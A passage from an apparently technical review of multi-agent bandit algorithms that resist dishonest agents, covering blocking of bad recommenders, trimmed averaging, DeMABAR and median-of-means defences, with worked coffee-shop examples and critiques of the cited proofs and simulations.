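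When an arm returns, the agent has to test it again because the uncertainty bonus has grown since the last test. Its pulls of that arm eventually total order log T/Δ², as they would if it worked alone. With the constant c = 8 that Vial and colleagues use in their simulations, the theorem gives a regret of at least log T/Δ for each inferior arm in the long run. This bound does not depend on the number of honest agents, so a larger group offers no protection.

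However, the long-run effect can take millions of rounds to appear. In a chain of 25 honest shops and one dishonest one, an honest shop asks the dishonest shop only about 13 times in 100,000 rounds, so it tests at most 13 bad blends on that shop's advice. Even if the dishonest shop never repeated itself, it would need about 2,400 phases, or nearly six million rounds, to recommend all the remaining inferior blends to one honest shop. If it named blends at random, it would need about 165 million rounds. These estimates, which are not in the paper, suggest that a lone dishonest agent does limited damage in practice, while several can do a lot. With ten dishonest shops among 35, an honest shop asks a dishonest one about 93 times in 100,000 rounds, nearly once for each inferior blend.

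### Blocking agents that give bad advice

Vial and colleagues (2020) propose a blocking rule based on each agent's own tests. If another agent recommends an arm and it isn't the agent's most-pulled arm in the next phase, j, the agent ignores the recommender until phase j^η. The exponent η is greater than 1 and usually 2. With η = 2, a block that starts in phase 10 lasts until phase 100, and one that starts in phase 100 lasts until phase 10,000.

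Blocks have to start short because honest agents also give bad advice. Early on, an honest shop may misjudge its own blends or may not have tried any good ones yet. It may also recommend a good blend that gets poor ratings by chance in the shop that asked. If such mistakes led to permanent blocks, the best arm might never spread. By the time blocks become long, honest agents rarely make these mistakes. Vial and colleagues (2020) compare the rule to the moderation policies of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations.

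Suppose a shop recognises every bad blend as soon as it tries it. A dishonest shop can then place bad blends there at the end of phases 1, 5 and 37, and the third starts a block that lasts until phase 1,444, or about two million rounds. Ten dishonest shops could place about 30 bad blends in 100,000 rounds, compared with 93 chances without blocking.

The same schedule explains why a dishonest agent's advice costs only a fixed number of arms, however long the run. With η = 2, each block squares the time until the next bad recommendation, which doubles the logarithm of the time. The number of pulls that a bad arm receives is proportional to this logarithm, so it also doubles from one bad arm to the next. Adding up a doubling series gives about twice its last term, and the theorem allows three arms' worth of regret per dishonest agent. Each honest agent's regret is therefore of order

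(m + K/n) · log T / Δ

where m is the number of dishonest agents.

The proof must treat early times separately because a dishonest agent can recommend many arms while blocks are still short. Vial and colleagues (2020) assume that all K arms may be recommended before round T^(1/K). An agent that explores K arms until then has regret of order K · log(T^(1/K))/Δ, which equals log T/Δ, the regret from a single arm over the full run. This step works only for enormous T. With 100 arms and 100,000 rounds, for example, T^(1/K) is about 1.1.

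The bound holds whatever the dishonest agents do. Vial and colleagues (2020) suspect, but do not prove, that the linear dependence on m is unavoidable, because a dishonest agent can behave exactly like an honest one until late in the run, and blocking it earlier would mean blocking honest agents too.

### When cooperation still pays

Without constants, cooperation beats working alone when m + K/n is less than K. For 100 arms and 25 honest agents, that means fewer than 96 dishonest agents. The theorem is less generous. If all inferior arms have the same gap Δ, each agent holds S permanent arms and η = 2, it gives

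regret ≤ (2c · log T / Δ) × min( 3(m + 2) + S + 1, K − 1 ) + a constant

The second factor is the number of inferior arms the agent in effect explores. An agent on its own explores 99. The table uses S = 4.

| Dishonest agents (m) | m + K/n | Arms explored under the theorem | Share of the 99 explored alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14 | 14% |
| 10 | 14 | 41 | 41% |
| 29 | 33 | 98 | 99% |
| 96 | 100 | 99 | 100% |

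Most of the gain remains with one dishonest agent, and more than half remains with ten. The guaranteed gain disappears at 29, and at 96 even the formula without constants gives no gain. For the best arm to be in some honest agent's set with high probability, each agent needs twelve permanent arms, which raises the first two rows to 22 and 49 arms.

Twenty-nine malicious agents outnumber the honest ones. The scheme does not need an honest majority, because each agent checks advice against its own rewards and one good recommendation is enough. Defences in which neighbours exchange reward averages, such as the one by Hu and colleagues, do need a majority of honest neighbours.

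The constant in the theorem is a much bigger problem than the factor 3. It covers the time before the best arm has reached every honest agent, and its largest part is about 7 × 10³⁹ rounds for a gap of 0.1, S = 4, c = 8 and η = 2. The theorem thus shows how regret grows in the limit but gives no useful guarantee for any feasible run, so evidence about realistic runs has to come from simulations.

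Vial and colleagues (2020) simulated 25 honest and 10 dishonest agents with 100 arms, where the best arm averaged 0.95, the next 0.85 and the others less. The dishonest agents either recommended random arms or observed everything and recommended whichever inferior arm the asking agent had pulled least. Under both strategies, agents that used blocking had less than half the regret of agents that trusted every recommendation, and their regret was closer to that of agents that knew from the start whom to ignore than to that of agents that worked alone. Over several values of m, K and η, regret after 100,000 rounds was 40% to 46% of what it was without blocking. When the average rewards were derived from MovieLens film ratings, this ratio was 48% to 65%. The value of η made little difference.

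The better-informed strategy also made trusting agents drop the best arm after about 60,000 rounds, which shows up as a bump in their regret. Vial and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the UCB rule's preference for arms with few pulls, and a rough calculation supports them. At that point a phase lasts about 490 rounds, and an untried arm that is 0.4 worse than the best gets about 275 pulls before its index falls below the best arm's, which makes it the most-pulled arm of the phase. If the best arm is one the agent can replace, the agent then discards it and keeps the bad one. Blocking doesn't catch this case either, because it applies only to recommendations that fail to become the most-pulled arm.

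### Why blocking can fail on a line

The 2020 theorem assumes that every agent can ask every other. In large groups, this raises each honest agent's regret if the number of dishonest agents grows too, because all of them can reach it. Suppose K = 100 and there is one dishonest agent for every ten honest ones. Then m + K/n is 3 + 3.3 = 6.3 with 30 honest agents and 30 + 0.3 = 30.3 with 300, so each honest agent has nearly five times the regret in the larger group. A sparse network would limit this exposure, but it slows the spread of the best arm. Chawla and colleagues found that, with no dishonest agents and phases ending at j², the extra regret from spreading grows like n² on a ring and only like (log n)² when all agents are connected.

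Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, showed that the original blocking rule can break down on a sparse network. In a fully connected group, every agent can ask the holder of the best arm directly, so a mistaken block between two honest agents only causes a delay. On a line, each agent receives recommendations from upstream through one neighbour, so blocking that neighbour cuts it off from every agent upstream.

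In one example, an even number of honest agents form a line, and one dishonest agent is linked to all of them. There are as many arms as honest agents, and each arm always gives the same reward. With eight honest agents, arm 1 gives a reward of 1, arms 2 to 4 give between 0.87 and 0.93, and arms 5 to 8 give 0. Agents 5 to 8 start with only zero-reward arms, so a recommendation of arm 1 has to reach them from the other half of the line.

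Most of the time, the dishonest agent recommends an arm that the asking agent already holds and is about to pull most. No agent ever has a reason to block the dishonest agent. At phase 256, it recommends arm 4 to agent 6. In the next phase, agent 6 asks agent 5, an honest neighbour that knows only worthless arms and recommends one of them. Agent 6 pulls arm 4 far more than the arm agent 5 recommended, so the blocking rule makes it block agent 5 until phase 66,564 (258²). The dishonest agent caused this block by recommending a comparatively good arm.

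When that block runs out, the dishonest agent does the same to the next agent in the line. It recommends the slightly better arm 3 to agent 7. Agent 6 recommends something worse, so agent 7 blocks agent 6 until phase 66,566², or about 4.4 billion. Agent 8 then blocks agent 7 in the same way. Each block begins just before the best arm would reach the next agent. Agent 8 first learns of arm 1 around phase 2 × 10¹⁹, after about 4 × 10³⁸ rounds, and until then it loses at least 0.067 per round.

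In general, the expected regret of the last agent on a line of n honest agents is at least of order

min( log T + exp(exp(n/3)), T / (log T)⁷ )

This regret is nearly linear until T exceeds a doubly exponential function of n. Without blocking, information travels down a line in a number of phases proportional to n.

The theorem shows that no bound of the original form can hold on every connected network, but the scenario used in its proof is extremely improbable. Agent 5 must ask the dishonest agent in each of the first 255 phases, although it has two other neighbours to choose from, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10¹²¹. Vial and colleagues (2022) call this probability constant, which is correct because it does not change with n, and for long lines the doubly exponential delay outweighs the small probability. For eight agents, the probability is so small that the scenario adds a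 negligible amount to expected regret. Milder chains of mistaken blocks are far more likely, and the simulations can show their effect.

### A more cautious rule

The revised rule also requires an agent to be confident in its own choice of arm before it blocks a recommender. At the end of phase j, an agent blocks a recommender only if it has pulled the recommended arm at most κ_j times in total and its own most-pulled arm has been the same in every phase since an earlier phase θ_j, where κ_j and θ_j are parameters. In the example on the line, agent 6 had only just switched to arm 4 when it received agent 5's bad recommendation, so under the new rule it would not have blocked agent 5.

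The proof that honest agents eventually stop blocking each other uses the second condition. Suppose shop 1 has had the same favourite blend since phase θ_j. If enough phases have passed, its honest neighbour, shop 2, has asked shop 1 for a recommendation at least once in that time and received that favourite. Shop 2's favourite can't have become much worse since then, because shop 2 drops a good blend only for one that performs about as well. So when shop 1 asks shop 2, shop 2 recommends a blend nearly as good as shop 1's favourite, and shop 1 serves that blend more than κ_j times. The two conditions for blocking therefore cannot both hold between honest neighbours. Once the blocks from earlier mistakes expire, the best arm spreads from agent to agent.

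If the honest agents are connected to each other without going through a dishonest one, agent i's regret is of order

( d(i) + K/n ) · log T / Δ

plus a term that does not grow with T, where d(i) is the number of i's own neighbours that are dishonest. In the fully connected case d(i) equals m, and the leading term is the same as in the 2020 theorem. An agent with no dishonest neighbours has the same leading term, including its constant, as in a group with no dishonest members at all. The reason is that after the best arm has spread, its honest neighbours recommend nothing else. They may still be testing bad arms that dishonest agents suggested to them, but they don't pass these on.

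The term that does not grow with T is now polynomial in the number of agents, the number of arms and 1/Δ. For 25 honest and 10 dishonest agents, all connected, with 100 arms and a gap Δ of 0.1, it is of the order of a million rounds before constants and logarithms. The corresponding expression from 2020 is about 7 × 10²⁰, also before constants. Distant dishonest agents still increase the new term, because an honest agent that asks a dishonest neighbour loses a chance to hear about the best arm, which delays the agents further along the network.

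With the parameter values suggested for the theorem, the new rule almost never blocks any agent. The threshold is κ_j = j^(1/3)/(K²S), which for 100 arms and four permanent arms stays below 1 until phase 6.4 × 10¹³. Because the UCB rule pulls every new arm at least once, no recommended arm's pull count can fall below the threshold before about round 4 × 10²⁷. Until then, the agents behave exactly like the trusting agents of the original scheme.

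Vial and colleagues (2022) found these values too conservative in practice and used κ_j = j^1.5 and θ_j = j − log j in their simulations. From the third phase on, j^1.5 exceeds the number of rounds in a phase, so any arm the agent tries for the first time meets the first condition, even the best arm. In effect, the simulated agents block a recommender when the new arm fails to become their favourite and that favourite has not changed for about the last log j phases, which is about five phases at phase 200. The theorem does not cover this version, because for phases ending at j² and η = 2 it requires κ_j to grow more slowly than √j.

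### The simulations on random networks

The simulations again use 25 honest and 10 dishonest agents with 100 arms, but each pair of agents is linked with probability p, set to 1, 1/2 or 1/4. Vial and colleagues (2022) ran 100 trials for each setting and compared the two blocking rules with trusting agents and with agents that learn alone.

The original rule performed worse as links became fewer. It did worse than the trusting agents when dishonest agents recommended random arms, and worse than agents that learned alone when they recommended the arms that the asking agent had pulled least. Its results also varied widely between trials, as one would expect if mistaken blocks sometimes cut off part of the network for a long time.

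The revised rule beat both trusting and solitary agents at every value of p, and its regret fell as the network became sparser. An honest agent has ten dishonest neighbours when p is 1 and 2.5 on average when p is 1/4. By the formula behind the table above, this reduces the number of arms it explores from 41 to about 18, although the simulated rule is not the one in the theorem. The original rule did slightly better than the revised one when all agents were connected, where aggressive blocking does little harm, but the difference was not statistically significant under the more damaging strategy. Results were similar with MovieLens averages and 15 dishonest agents. They were also similar when dishonest agents recommended the second-best arm to anyone who hadn't yet found the best one, which makes them look helpful while hiding the best arm.

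In their simulations, Vial and colleagues (2022) redrew the network until the honest agents were connected to each other, and redrew the permanent arms until some honest agent had the best one. The scheme has no protection when either condition fails. With four permanent arms per agent, the second condition rules out about 36% of the draws. The reported savings therefore apply to groups that meet both conditions, and a real group could not check either, since it knows neither who is honest nor which arm is best.

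### Where a dishonest agent does most harm

Over a long run, the group's loss depends on how many honest agents a dishonest one can talk to. Under the theorem, each link between a dishonest and an honest agent adds at most three arms' worth of regret, so the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of these links. A dishonest shop with twenty honest neighbours can cause the chain up to twenty times as much loss as one with a single honest neighbour.

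Before the best arm has spread, the position of dishonest agents in the network matters more than the number of links they have. The bound on the spreading time grows when some honest agent has a large share of dishonest neighbours, and when the honest part of the network has a bottleneck. Agents on the far side of a bottleneck depend on the few agents that connect them to the rest, so a dishonest neighbour that takes up those few agents' requests for recommendations delays every agent on the far side.

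A dishonest agent does the most damage when it separates honest agents from each other. Suppose 25 honest shops can communicate only through a dishonest head office. Each shop then knows only its permanent blends and whatever the head office recommends. If the head office always recommends the second-best blend, the shops that don't stock A permanently never find it. Their regret is at least the gap between the two blends on every customer, so their total regret grows linearly and eventually exceeds what they would have had learning alone. No blocking rule helps, because the shops have nobody else to ask. A head office that was out of order would have much the same effect. If one of the shops were dishonest instead, only the head office would have a dishonest neighbour, and the other shops would be unaffected in the long run.

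The chain could protect itself by having each shop permanently test more blends. A shop that tests all 100 cannot be cut off from the best one, but it gains nothing from cooperating.

These conclusions come from the bounds and from the assumption that honest agents are connected. Neither paper by Vial and colleagues compares different positions for the same number of dishonest agents. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) make that comparison in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* and find that well-chosen positions consistently strengthen an attack. However, they study networks that train a shared machine-learning model by averaging, and their results do not concern bandits.

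## False reward reports between neighbours

A recommendation identifies one arm and gives little information about the others. Agents that share reward averages can use thousands of pulls they did not make, but a dishonest neighbour can then put a false number directly into their estimates. An agent could test each report by pulling the arm itself, but that would use up the pulls that sharing was meant to save. The defences in this setting instead compare the neighbours' reports with one another, so they need an honest majority.

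The network has no server. Each agent regularly tells its neighbours how often it has pulled each arm and what it earned from it. As before, each agent knows only an upper limit, either a number f or a share α, on how many of its neighbours are dishonest.

### The lies that researchers have tested

The simplest false report reverses the truth. Hu and colleagues simulate a dishonest agent that reports 0.1 for an arm that averages 0.9 and overstates how often it has pulled the arm. The inflated count does great damage if agents weight reports by number of pulls. Suppose 19 honest shops have each served 1,000 cups of blend A at an average of 0.6, and a dishonest shop claims to have served a million at an average of 0.1. The weighted average is then 0.11. The defences below therefore give every accepted report the same weight, regardless of the claimed count.

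*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) includes an attack in which every reported number is plausible. Four arms have average rewards of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, but a dishonest agent reports 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes the second-best arm look best. The dishonest agent copies its pull counts from an honest one.

Both papers also test random bias. The liar picks a bias for each arm and adds it to the average, along with fresh noise for each neighbour, so each neighbour receives slightly different figures.

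In the most demanding test, by Zhu and colleagues, the lying agent knows the whole system, including the defence, and sends each neighbour a different report. It claims slightly more pulls than the neighbour has made, so that its report looks well founded. For the best arm, it sends the second-lowest average among the reports that the neighbour will consider, and for every other arm the second-highest. If the neighbour discards only the lowest and highest reports, these are about the most harmful values it will accept.

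### Trimming the extremes

Seven shops report their average ratings of blend A, whose true average is 0.60. Two dishonest shops report 0, and the five honest ones report 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. The plain mean is 0.43, which puts A below blend B's 0.5. A trimmed average drops the same number of reports from each end before averaging. Dropping two from each end leaves 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, which average 0.59, so A stays ahead.

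The number of reports dropped from each end must be at least the number of liars. If three of seven shops falsely reported 0 and the other four reported 0.58 to 0.61, dropping two reports from each end would leave 0, 0.58 and 0.59, which average 0.39.

A false report survives trimming only if it falls between two honest ones. There are at most two liars, so if one lie survives, at least one of the two reports dropped at each end is honest. The liars can therefore move the estimate only within the range of the honest reports, and that range narrows as the honest shops serve more cups.

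Trimming also introduces a small error in this example. The honest reports average 0.60, but the trimmed average is 0.59 because the rule removed two lies from the bottom and two honest reports from the top. A larger network would not correct this. If 200 of 700 shops reported 0, trimming 200 from each end would again keep only the lower three-fifths of the honest reports. The error shrinks only when each shop collects more ratings, which brings the honest reports closer together.

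Trimming also fails if agents report something other than their own averages. In many cooperative algorithms, agents repeatedly average each other's current estimates, a method known as running consensus. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, four connected agents pull an arm that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and one dishonest agent always reports 1/3. Each honest agent receives three estimates, keeps the middle one and averages it with its own. After one pull each, the honest agents' estimates are 0 or 1, so an honest agent keeps the false 1/3 whenever the other two honest agents differ, which happens half the time. This lowers its expected estimate from 1/2 to 11/24.

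If a dishonest agent's reports lower its neighbours' estimates, and the honest agents then send each other those estimates, the error carries over to the next round and never disappears. In a simulation with ten agents, one of them dishonest, two earlier algorithms that share estimates this way had regret that seemed to grow linearly, even though the agents trimmed the reports they received. When agents report only the averages of their own rewards, each honest report approaches the true mean reward whatever the dishonest agents do.

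### Falling back on one's own rewards

In the algorithm by Zhu and colleagues, agents send their own averages and counts after every round. For each arm, an agent ignores any neighbour whose count is less than its own divided by κ, a constant between 1 and 2. Without this check, a shop that had served a blend three times would have as much influence as one that had served it three thousand times. If more than 2f reports remain, the agent drops the f highest and the f lowest and averages the rest with its own figure. Otherwise it uses only its own average. It then applies the UCB rule with the bonus

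√( 2g · log t / n )

Here n counts only the agent's own pulls, so an inflated count from a neighbour can't make the agent overconfident. The factor g is 1 when the agent relies on its own average, which gives the bonus of UCB1. When b reports survive trimming,

g = κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)²

which is always below 1. With κ = 1.5, g is 0.81 for one surviving report and 0.42 for nine.

Every honest agent's regret is at most a constant plus the sum, over the inferior arms, of 8/Δ times the largest value that g · log t reaches during the run. Since g never exceeds 1, this bound is never higher than the one proved for UCB1 in 2002. It holds in any network, even for an agent with no neighbours.

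To guarantee that cooperation helps, Zhu and colleagues require every agent to have at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is the maximum number that may lie. The honest agent that has pulled a given arm the least never rejects an honest neighbour for having too few pulls, so its count check removes at most f reports, all from liars. At least 2f + 1 reports remain, and trimming removes 2f of them, so at least one survives. This agent's bonus is therefore smaller than a lone learner's, and the upper bound on the honest agents' total regret is strictly lower than if they all learned alone. The argument guarantees a benefit for only one agent per arm at any moment, so the total benefit may be small.

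The factor g never falls below κ/4, so the ceiling stays above a quarter of the lone learner's, however many honest neighbours an agent has. This floor comes from a step in the proof that allows half of the total weight to rest on a single honest report. But the same proof gives each surviving lie its own surrounding pair of honest reports, so no honest report can carry more than 1/(b + 1) of the weight. A tighter proof could probably lower the floor for neighbourhoods of moderate size.

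Zhu and colleagues also state a lower bound on an honest agent's regret. For an agent with d neighbours, it is of order

log T / max(d − 2f + 1, 1)

The published statement has an extra factor of log T that the proof does not support. According to the proof, trimming discards 2f reports, so the agent learns from at most d − 2f neighbours and its own rewards. This argument applies only to defences that trim, although Hu and colleagues cite the bound as a limit for the whole problem. It is doubtful even for trimming, because the discarded reports help determine which ones remain. For example, the median of many honest reports is a single report, but if the errors are normally distributed, it is about as accurate as the mean of 64% of the reports.

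In the simulations, each run 50 times for 10,000 rounds, five agents, one of them a liar, had lower regret than UCB1 learners working alone, although some agents had fewer than the four neighbours that the theorem requires. In a network of ten firms choosing among twenty advertisements, the algorithm did about equally well against random bias and against the liar with full knowledge.

The algorithm did less well when the links between agents changed from round to round. With ten agents, two of them dishonest, the honest agents sometimes had higher regret than agents learning alone. According to the theorem for changing networks, the algorithm improves on learning alone whenever there is some chance that all agents have at least 3f + 1 neighbours, which is seven here. If each link is present with probability 0.8, that happens in only about 5% of rounds. More importantly, the theorems compare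 the algorithm's upper bound on regret with the bound for UCB1, and a lower bound of this kind does not ensure lower regret.

### DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues prove only a constant-factor improvement, while honest groups gain in proportion to their size. Their algorithm, DeMABAR, is designed to keep most of that gain. It uses epochs like BARBAR's, with lengths fixed in advance as in BARBAT. For simplicity, suppose that every neighbourhood has v members, including the agent itself.

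Epoch m lasts

λK · 4^(m−1) / ((1 − 2α)v)

rounds, where λ = 512 · log(2MT). Because the length is fixed, all agents start and finish together, and a liar can't prolong an epoch. During the epoch, an agent plans to pull each arm

min( 16 / (estimated gap)², 4^(m−1) ) · λ / ((1 − 2α)v)

times, using the gap it estimated in the previous epoch. All estimates start at 1. The remaining rounds go to the arm that looked best, as in BARBAT, and the agent picks arms at random in these proportions.

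The factor 16 accounts for differences between honest agents' estimates of the same gap. The proof shows that these estimates differ by at most a factor of 4, so the numbers of pulls the agents need differ by at most a factor of 16. If an agent pulls an arm 16 times as often as its own estimate requires, it collects enough data for all its honest neighbours.

At the end of the epoch, the agent sends its neighbours its total reward for each arm and the number of pulls it had planned. The recipient first checks the counts. It removes any neighbour that planned fewer than

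λ / ( (1 − 2α) · v · (estimated gap)² )

pulls of the arm. (The pseudocode has this test the wrong way round, but the explanation in the text is correct.) Honest neighbours pass because of the sixteenfold margin. If fewer than (1 − 2α)v reports are left, the agent assumes that something has gone wrong with its own requirement. It then restores all the reports and lowers the requirement to the smallest count among them.

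The agent divides each remaining total by the planned pulls, sorts the results and drops equal numbers from both ends until about (1 − 2α)v reports are left. For seven shops and α = 2/7, that leaves three, as in the example above. The agent averages these to get its new estimate for the arm. It then subtracts an eighth of each arm's old gap from that arm's estimate and takes the highest result as the value of the best arm. Each arm's new gap is this value minus the arm's estimate. As in BARBAR, no gap may fall below 2⁻ᵐ.

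The agent sorts its own average with the others and may drop it. In the algorithm by Zhu and colleagues, an agent always keeps its own average, which is sensible if only neighbours can lie but harmful if an outsider is changing the agent's own rewards.

### What DeMABAR guarantees

When some agents are dishonest, the regret of each honest agent is of order

(1 / (1 − 2α)) · [ (log²(MT) / v) · (sum of 1/gap over the inferior arms) + K · log(MT) · log(1/Δ) / (vΔ) ]

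where Δ is the smallest gap. Both terms fall in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) reflects the share of reports that survive trimming. It is 1.7 if the algorithm tolerates a fifth of the neighbourhood lying, 3 for a third and 10 for 45%. An agent pays it even if all its neighbours turn out to be honest, because the algorithm has to fix α in advance.

If neighbourhoods differ in size, v in the first term is the size of the smallest neighbourhood among those of the agent and its neighbours. In the second term, v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the whole network, so a single poorly connected shop lengthens everyone's epochs.

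The same algorithm handles an outside attacker who alters rewards. If the attacker alters the rewards of at most a fraction α of the agents in every neighbourhood, the regret bound does not depend on the corruption budget C, even if the attacker sees each pull before acting. The bound also holds for the agents whose rewards the attacker changes, since they can discard their own false averages. If the attacker reaches more agents, each agent's regret increases by a term of order C/((1 − 2α)v).

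Trimming rules out the attack by Zuo and colleagues, who steered a group of twenty by altering only one agent's rewards, because that agent's average would be far below all the others and would be removed. In a chain of twenty connected shops with α = 0.2, an attacker would have to reach at least five shops to have any lasting effect, and the total amount of tampering would then have to grow in proportion to the length of the run.

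The proof has a gap, however. It writes the trimmed average as a weighted average of honest reports and then treats the weights as fixed in advance, although trimming selects reports by their values. This leaves out the small error in the coffee example, where the lies caused the rule to drop the highest honest reports. If a third of a fully connected group reports very high values for an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, trimming removes those reports and the lower half of the honest ones. For ten arms and 50,000 rounds, a rough calculation suggests that the resulting error exceeds what the proof allows in groups of more than about 1,500 agents. The error stays within that limit in smaller groups, but the gain can't keep growing in proportion to v while the share of liars stays the same.

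### Why messages travel only one hop

When an attacker corrupts only the rewards, every agent is honest, so agents can safely pass on each other's reports. DeMABAR then lets reports travel w steps through the network, which takes w rounds per epoch and enlarges each agent's neighbourhood. A shop with four neighbours might receive reports from twenty shops two steps away.

When agents may lie, Hu and colleagues have each agent accept reports only from its immediate neighbours, because a dishonest agent can change the reports it passes on. Suppose a shop has five neighbours, one of them a liar, and each passes on reports from five further shops. The liar could falsify six of the thirty reports the shop receives. If those five further shops reach the network only through the liar, trimming would have to allow for six false reports instead of one. Digital signatures would let the recipient detect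 altered reports, but Hu and colleagues do not consider them.

### How large a neighbourhood has to be

For each inferior arm, DeMABAR's regret is of order log²(MT), divided by (1 − 2α)v, compared with log T for a lone UCB learner. Leaving out constants and the second term of the bound, cooperation pays only if

v > log²(MT) / ((1 − 2α) · log T)

The table gives the smallest fully connected group that satisfies this condition. These figures follow from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

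| Share of liars tolerated (α) | 50,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 agents | 21 agents |
| 0.2 | 32 agents | 37 agents |
| 1/3 | 62 agents | 71 agents |
| 0.45 | 247 agents | 274 agents |

The required neighbourhood size grows with the length of the run, because log² T grows faster than log T. For any fixed size, the guarantee therefore eventually becomes worse than the one for learning alone. By contrast, the bound by Zhu and colleagues never exceeds the lone learner's.

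The constants make the comparison much less favourable to DeMABAR. Its proof multiplies the log² term by 43 × 512, or about 22,000, while the theorem for UCB1 multiplies log T by 8. With these constants, α = 1/3 and 50,000 rounds, DeMABAR's bound is lower than UCB1's only once the group reaches about 450,000 agents, far beyond the size at which the proof's allowance for error breaks down. Proof constants usually overstate regret by a wide margin, so cooperation may still help in smaller groups, but the case for it rests on the simulations.

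### The simulations of DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues ran 50 trials of 50,000 rounds for each setting, with α = 1/3. In their tests with corrupted rewards, an attacker lowered the rewards of the better arms, either at all ten agents or at three of them with a larger budget. DeMABAR had the lowest regret in both cases. The algorithm by Zhu and colleagues had almost linear regret when the attacker could reach every agent, as expected, because it treats each agent's own rewards as reliable.

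Hu and colleagues tested dishonest agents in a small network with two liars, placed so that each honest agent had at most one dishonest neighbour. The liars either reversed the averages and inflated their counts or added random bias. DeMABAR did best against both kinds of false report, but lone learners using an algorithm designed for both random and adversarial rewards did about as well. Hu and colleagues point out that liars cannot affect an agent that ignores its neighbours, and suggest that the network was too small for cooperation to show its advantage. They expect DeMABAR to do much better in larger networks but did not test any.

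The design of the epochs is another reason. Epoch m uses the smaller of 4^(m−1) and 16/(estimated gap)². An estimated gap is never greater than 1, so the second number is at least 16, while the first is 1, 4 and 16 in epochs 1 to 3. If all neighbourhoods are the same size, the agents therefore pull all arms equally often for three epochs, whatever rewards they see. The simulations used 5 · log(4M²T) for λ, which is 84 for ten agents, because the theorem's value of about 7,100 would make the first epoch last 21,000 rounds. Even with the smaller value, three epochs take about 5,300 rounds for ten connected agents and ten arms.

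The average rewards in the simulations were random numbers between 0.1 and 0.9, so each agent loses about 0.33 per round of equal exploration, or 1,700 in total. By the rough count for the UCB rule, a lone UCB1 learner, which the comparison did not include, would lose only about 840 over the whole run if the averages were evenly spaced. This estimate is hard to reconcile with DeMABAR's reported win over the algorithm by Zhu and colleagues, which should lose roughly as much as UCB1 or less.

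The description of the experiments is inconsistent, so it does not settle the matter. It says that rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of at most 0.9, and that the attacker in the corruption tests acts whenever a reward equals 1. Such rewards would practically never reach 1, so the attack would never begin. The actual experiments probably used a different reward distribution or a different attack.

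The lies were also fairly easy to catch, because trimming removes a report of 0.1 among several near 0.9. A liar that sends the second-lowest plausible value would have been a harder test, and Zhu and colleagues had already tried this attack on their own algorithm.

### Messages altered in transit

Some researchers assume that false data arise by chance or through limited tampering, not from agents that may send anything. In *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, Dubey and Pentland (2020) assume that each reported reward is replaced, with a small probability ε, by a random draw from some fixed distribution. Agents send individual rewards instead of averages so that the recipient can discard outliers. The recipient uses half of the rewards to find a central interval, then averages the rewards from the other half that fall within it. Sending individual rewards conflicts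 with privacy, since the paper's privacy-preserving algorithm sends only averages with added noise. Dubey and Pentland leave combining the two algorithms for future work.

Reports can travel several hops. If every agent along the way also replaces a report with probability ε, a report that travels up to γ hops is false with probability at most γε, and the same analysis applies. One-hop communication is necessary only when a liar can choose which reports to change.

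If a fraction ε of reports are false, they can shift an arm's average by up to σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, however many reports arrive. The regret bound therefore uses Δ − 2σ√ε in place of the gap Δ and holds only when this difference is positive. The theorem's stated condition is ε < Δ/(2σ), but it should be ε < (Δ/(2σ))². For a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this correction lowers the limit on false reports from 10% to 1%.

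In the simulation, 200 agents faced five arms, and one report in a thousand was false. The group had far lower regret than lone UCB1 learners and slightly higher regret than a group with no false reports. Even at this low rate, the theorem does not cover gaps in average reward below about 0.03. The simulation drew average rewards at random between 0.3 and 0.7, which puts the two best arms closer than that in about a third of cases.

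*One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) allows tampering with every message but limits each change to ε, which the agents don't know. A few well-placed agents explore with a method based on BARBAR, and the others copy their choices. The group's regret contains a term of order K·T·M·γ·ε, where γ is again the number of hops a message may travel. This term is linear in T, so each agent's regret keeps growing at a constant rate.

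They conjecture that linear growth is unavoidable, citing a lower bound for single learners whose rewards an adversary corrupts. Those learners have no clean data, but in their model the tampering affects only messages, so each agent receives its own rewards intact. If every agent ignored its messages and used the UCB rule, the group's regret would be of order MK log T for any ε, which contradicts the conjecture for long runs.

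The experiment used 50 agents, 500 rounds and ten arms, with an average reward of 1 for the best arm and 0.5 for the others. The tampering added a random amount between 0 and ε to each reported reward, with ε at most 0.01. The algorithm had lower regret than both agents running UCB1 alone and a group that shared rewards without a defence. But this tampering raises every arm's average by about ε/2 and leaves the gaps between arms unchanged, so the experiment did not test the algorithm against changes that could mislead the agents.

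## False reports to a central server

A server sends every client the same combined result, such as a list of arms still worth pulling, so a false report that changes this result misleads all of them. When neighbours share reports directly, a false report misleads only the agents linked to its sender.

Suppose 21 coffee shops report their average ratings for two blends to a head office, which takes the plain average. The 19 honest shops average 0.6 for blend A and 0.5 for blend B, but two dishonest shops report 0 for A and 1 for B. The overall averages are then 0.543 for A and 0.548 for B, so head office tells the honest shops to serve B. If reports have no fixed range, one dishonest client can be enough to mislead the server. In *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*, Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022) give the example of a client that reports honestly on every arm except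 the best, for which it reports minus infinity. A server that averages the reports then never picks the best arm, however many honest clients there are.

The server could trim extreme reports before averaging, as the agents in DeMABAR do. Demirel and colleagues use a median instead.

### The median of group means

The server divides the clients into groups at random, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of the group averages. Suppose three of the 21 shops are dishonest and report 0 for A. With seven groups of three, they can distort at most three group averages. If each is in a different group, those three groups average about 0.40, and the other four average, say, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.62. The median is the fourth of the seven values, 0.58, whereas the plain average of all 21 reports is 0.51. The median would still be 0.58 if the dishonest shops reported minus a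 million.

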